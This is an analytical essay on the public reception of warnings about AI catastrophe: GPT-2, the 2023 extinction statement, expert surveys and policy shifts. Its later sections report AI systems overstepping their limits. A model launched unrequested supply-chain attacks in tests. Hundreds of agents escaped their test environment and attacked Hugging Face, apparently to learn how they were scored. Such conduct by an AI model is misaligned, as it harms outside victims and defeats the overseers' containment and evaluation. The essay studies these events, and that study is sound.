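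The nine months without known misuse of GPT-2 do not show that delaying its release prevented any. Other people could make similar models, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. GPT-2 was probably not reliable enough to be worth abusing. OpenAI had never claimed harm was certain, and it expected misuse to become more likely as generated text improved. This was a reasonable warning about later models, but many people remembered only the claim about GPT-2.

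Seven years later, in April 2026, a commenter on the programmers' forum Hacker News put the GPT-2 episode first in a list of OpenAI's exaggerations. The thread was called *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*. The commenter also used OpenAI's coding tool and loved it. One comment is very weak evidence of a false-alarm effect, but it shows how someone can distrust a company's warnings while buying its products.

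### Restricted access in 2026

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would have the full capabilities. The version OpenAI began releasing two days later refuses advanced cyber requests.

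In 2019 OpenAI withheld a whole model, GPT-2, because of what text generators might do. With Astra it withheld one group of abilities and released the rest, so most customers gave up little. Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust. Nobody had asked for these attacks, and their targets were outside the model's assignment. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs. These results make the restrictions on Astra harder to dispute than the withholding of GPT-2, when Lipton could reasonably ask what was special about the model.

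The old suspicion persists, because a company that calls its product dangerous also advertises how powerful it is. A restricted launch is not always a warning, either. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026) reports that Google announced the model on 30 September and limited initial access to it, but companies may also stagger a launch because they are short of computers.

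### The extinction statement of 2023

Warnings about AI gained much more prominent supporters after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot descended from GPT-2, in late 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis, by then head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of the AI company Anthropic also signed. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn* counted more than 350 signatories.

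The Center for AI Safety said its *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously. This is a sensible way to reduce stigma, since a researcher who keeps quiet for fear of ridicule may speak up after learning that famous colleagues have the same worry. But the one-sentence statement gave no probability or date, and it did not ask anyone to stop doing anything, whereas Berg and his colleagues had named the experiments they would give up. That made it easy to sign, and company heads could do so while continuing to build larger models.

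In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called such talk fear-mongering. A week later the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded more like religion than research. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 article on risk in public debate, answers that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. That justifies some attention to the risk of extinction, but it does not settle how much to spend on it, because other unlikely disasters also need attention.

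American and British officials were already discussing extinction risk in 2023, and that November the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The statement may have encouraged them, but so may ChatGPT, which had shown millions of people what the technology could do.

### What experts estimated

The signatories were self-selected, so their views could not be taken as those of AI researchers in general. Katja Grace and her colleagues had surveyed a wider group in 2016, receiving responses from 352 researchers who had published at two leading conferences. Respondents divided their probabilities among five possible long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave 5 per cent to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) note in *Existential risk narratives about AI do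 not distract from its immediate harms* that people often cite this figure.

Later answers depended on the wording. In Grace's 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median was again 5 per cent when one group estimated the chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. It was 10 per cent when another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that the numbers are rough expressions of concern. Most of the researchers contacted did not reply.

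Forecasters with a good record were less worried than specialists in AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, an American group that studies prediction, the specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. The median among "superforecasters", people who had done unusually well in earlier forecasting contests, was 0.38 per cent.

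These low estimates would be more reassuring if experts had predicted the speed of AI progress well. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), from the same institute, says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating that speed. Faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but it does not show that the systems will be hard to control. A forecaster who was wrong about when a capability would arrive could still be right that the chance of extinction is small.

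Few experts expected extinction, but many gave it a probability that engineers would never accept for a bridge collapse. The median specialist put the chance at 5 per cent, and even if that estimate is rough, it makes the subject hard to call fringe.

### Whether the warnings distract from present harms

Ng and the *Nature* editors thought that talk of catastrophe drew attention away from harms AI was already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested this in three preregistered online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

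The researchers divided people into four groups, three of which read five headlines, each with a short introduction. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, a second about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in one newspaper's style, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated, among other things, how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how serious they would be.

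The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. The 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so.

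One result from the May experiment was consistent with distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the same correction, the difference just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.051). The larger June experiment found no such drop. Hoes and Gilardi therefore reported no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair.

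Their experiments cannot show how warnings affect an organisation with a limited budget. A participant can rate every danger highly, but a ministry that hires ten specialists in extinction may have no money for ten specialists in discrimination. Reading headlines once may also have less effect than years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence that warnings do not distract individuals, but leaves open their effects on funding and regulation. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

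Campaigners increasingly present AI's current harms and the risk of catastrophe together. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious tested messages on conservative and liberal men and women. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the most effective story began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then described a recent case of AI agents hacking another company, and finally turned to catastrophe. Focus groups show which messages appeal to people, not whether those messages change policy, but these participants evidently did not have to choose between concern about present harms and concern about future ones.

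### Whether radicals discredit moderates

Some people in AI policy fear that demands to halt all advanced AI make modest proposals look extreme, while others hope they make those proposals look reasonable. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested both possibilities in other movements, asking 1,116 Americans about animal rights groups and 1,656 about climate groups.

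Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and methods separately. In the climate movement, for example, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either marched peacefully, or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

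Radical methods made the moderate group more popular. In the animal rights experiment, support for the moderate group averaged 5.25 out of 7 when the other group used radical methods and 5.01 when it did not. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73.15 and 69.31 out of 100. Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Support for the radical animal rights activists fell from 3.94 to 2.99, a far larger change than the moderate group's gain. Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment.

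Simpson and his colleagues warned that participants read about the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which made them more likely to contrast the two. In politics, opponents can also insist that moderates and radicals are one movement. The participants were members of the public, and the scientists and trade association that excluded Drexler may judge by association more readily.

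The experiments apply only loosely to AI, because protest about AI has so far been small and mostly peaceful. PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, says in an account on the forum GreaterWrong that it has spent $600,000 since 2023. It describes a 300-person march in London as the largest AI safety protest to date. If Simpson's results carry over, a group with radical aims but without radical methods should have little effect on how the public sees moderate advocates. Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab suggests in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that AI campaigners could learn from the climate movement's variety of tactics. Simpson's results partly support that advice, since variety helped only when some activists used methods that made them unpopular.

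Most Americans already seem receptive to moderate proposals on AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 86 per cent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems and 56 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI. The institute campaigns for regulation and made respondents choose between two options, so its figures may overstate how strongly voters feel.

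### "Safety" falls out of official language

In 2025 governments began to drop the word "safety" from the names of their AI summits and institutes. The summit series that began at Bletchley Park continued in Paris in February with the AI Action Summit, where the American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" in his speech. Days later the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American government turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

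The renaming resembles Congress's removal of "molecular manufacturing" from the nanotechnology bill in 2003, but Congress replaced the question it had planned to ask, while the renamed institutes kept testing for some of the gravest dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. The British government said that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the change narrowed its work on everyday harms more than its work on catastrophe. A critic could say that fear of extinction diverted the institute from everyday harms, but a preference for national security explains the change at least as well. The new name did not soften the institute's findings, as its test of Astra shows.

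### The 2026 incidents and the calls to slow down

The hacking case that Engagious used in its messages happened between 11 and 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

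Ng saw no path from the software of 2015 to software that would "turn evil". The Hugging Face attack suggests that software can do harm without anything like evil intent, by pursuing a narrow goal through means its makers never approved. The attack did not come close to causing extinction, and it does not prove that a more capable system would try to harm people.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and called for companies and countries to coordinate on the pace of progress. Sam Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, while Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026). Later that month Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI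 model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. Dropping a release is better evidence of concern than signing a statement, because the company may lose sales.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported that he also pointed to his own company's delay. According to Axios, President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two weeks later, he signed a voluntary accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

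LeCun, who had mocked the caution over GPT-2, still maintained in September 2026 that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He may be right, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need human-level intelligence, so his argument is a better answer to predictions of superhuman machines than to concern about systems companies already run.

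### The damage so far

The warnings did not stigmatise AI research. Nanotechnologists had feared that talk of catastrophe would cost them their funding, but investors kept funding AI while its leading figures discussed extinction. Any stigma fell on the people who gave the warnings. Researchers and journalists ridiculed them, and the organisers of the 2023 statement evidently thought experts needed encouragement to speak. There is less evidence that the ridicule held back their research. At least one large funder, Open Philanthropy, was already looking for ways to help their field grow in 2016.

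There is little evidence of a false-alarm effect. Some people cite GPT-2 as a reason to discount later warnings, but nobody seems to have measured how many do, and the size of such effects is uncertain in research on tornado warnings, even though the same danger recurs. Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against the claim that the warnings divert public attention, but whether they divert money and official attention is still unknown. It is too early to say whether governments have written rules for the wrong danger, since much of the American response is still voluntary.

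AI probably escaped the worst damage because its products were useful. Unlike Drexler, AI companies could answer doubts about their field with a working translator or chatbot. By showing what AI could do, the same products also seem to have done more than any disaster to improve the standing of the warnings. ChatGPT made a vague possibility easier to imagine, and Hinton, Bengio and hundreds of others signed the statement three years before the attack on Hugging Face.

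Support from insiders also helped the warnings, since nobody could say that Hinton did not understand neural networks. But several of the most prominent insiders run companies that profit from the technology, so sceptics can still accuse them of advertising. Outside tests like those on Astra are the best answer to that charge, because they let people judge a warning without trusting the company that gave it.
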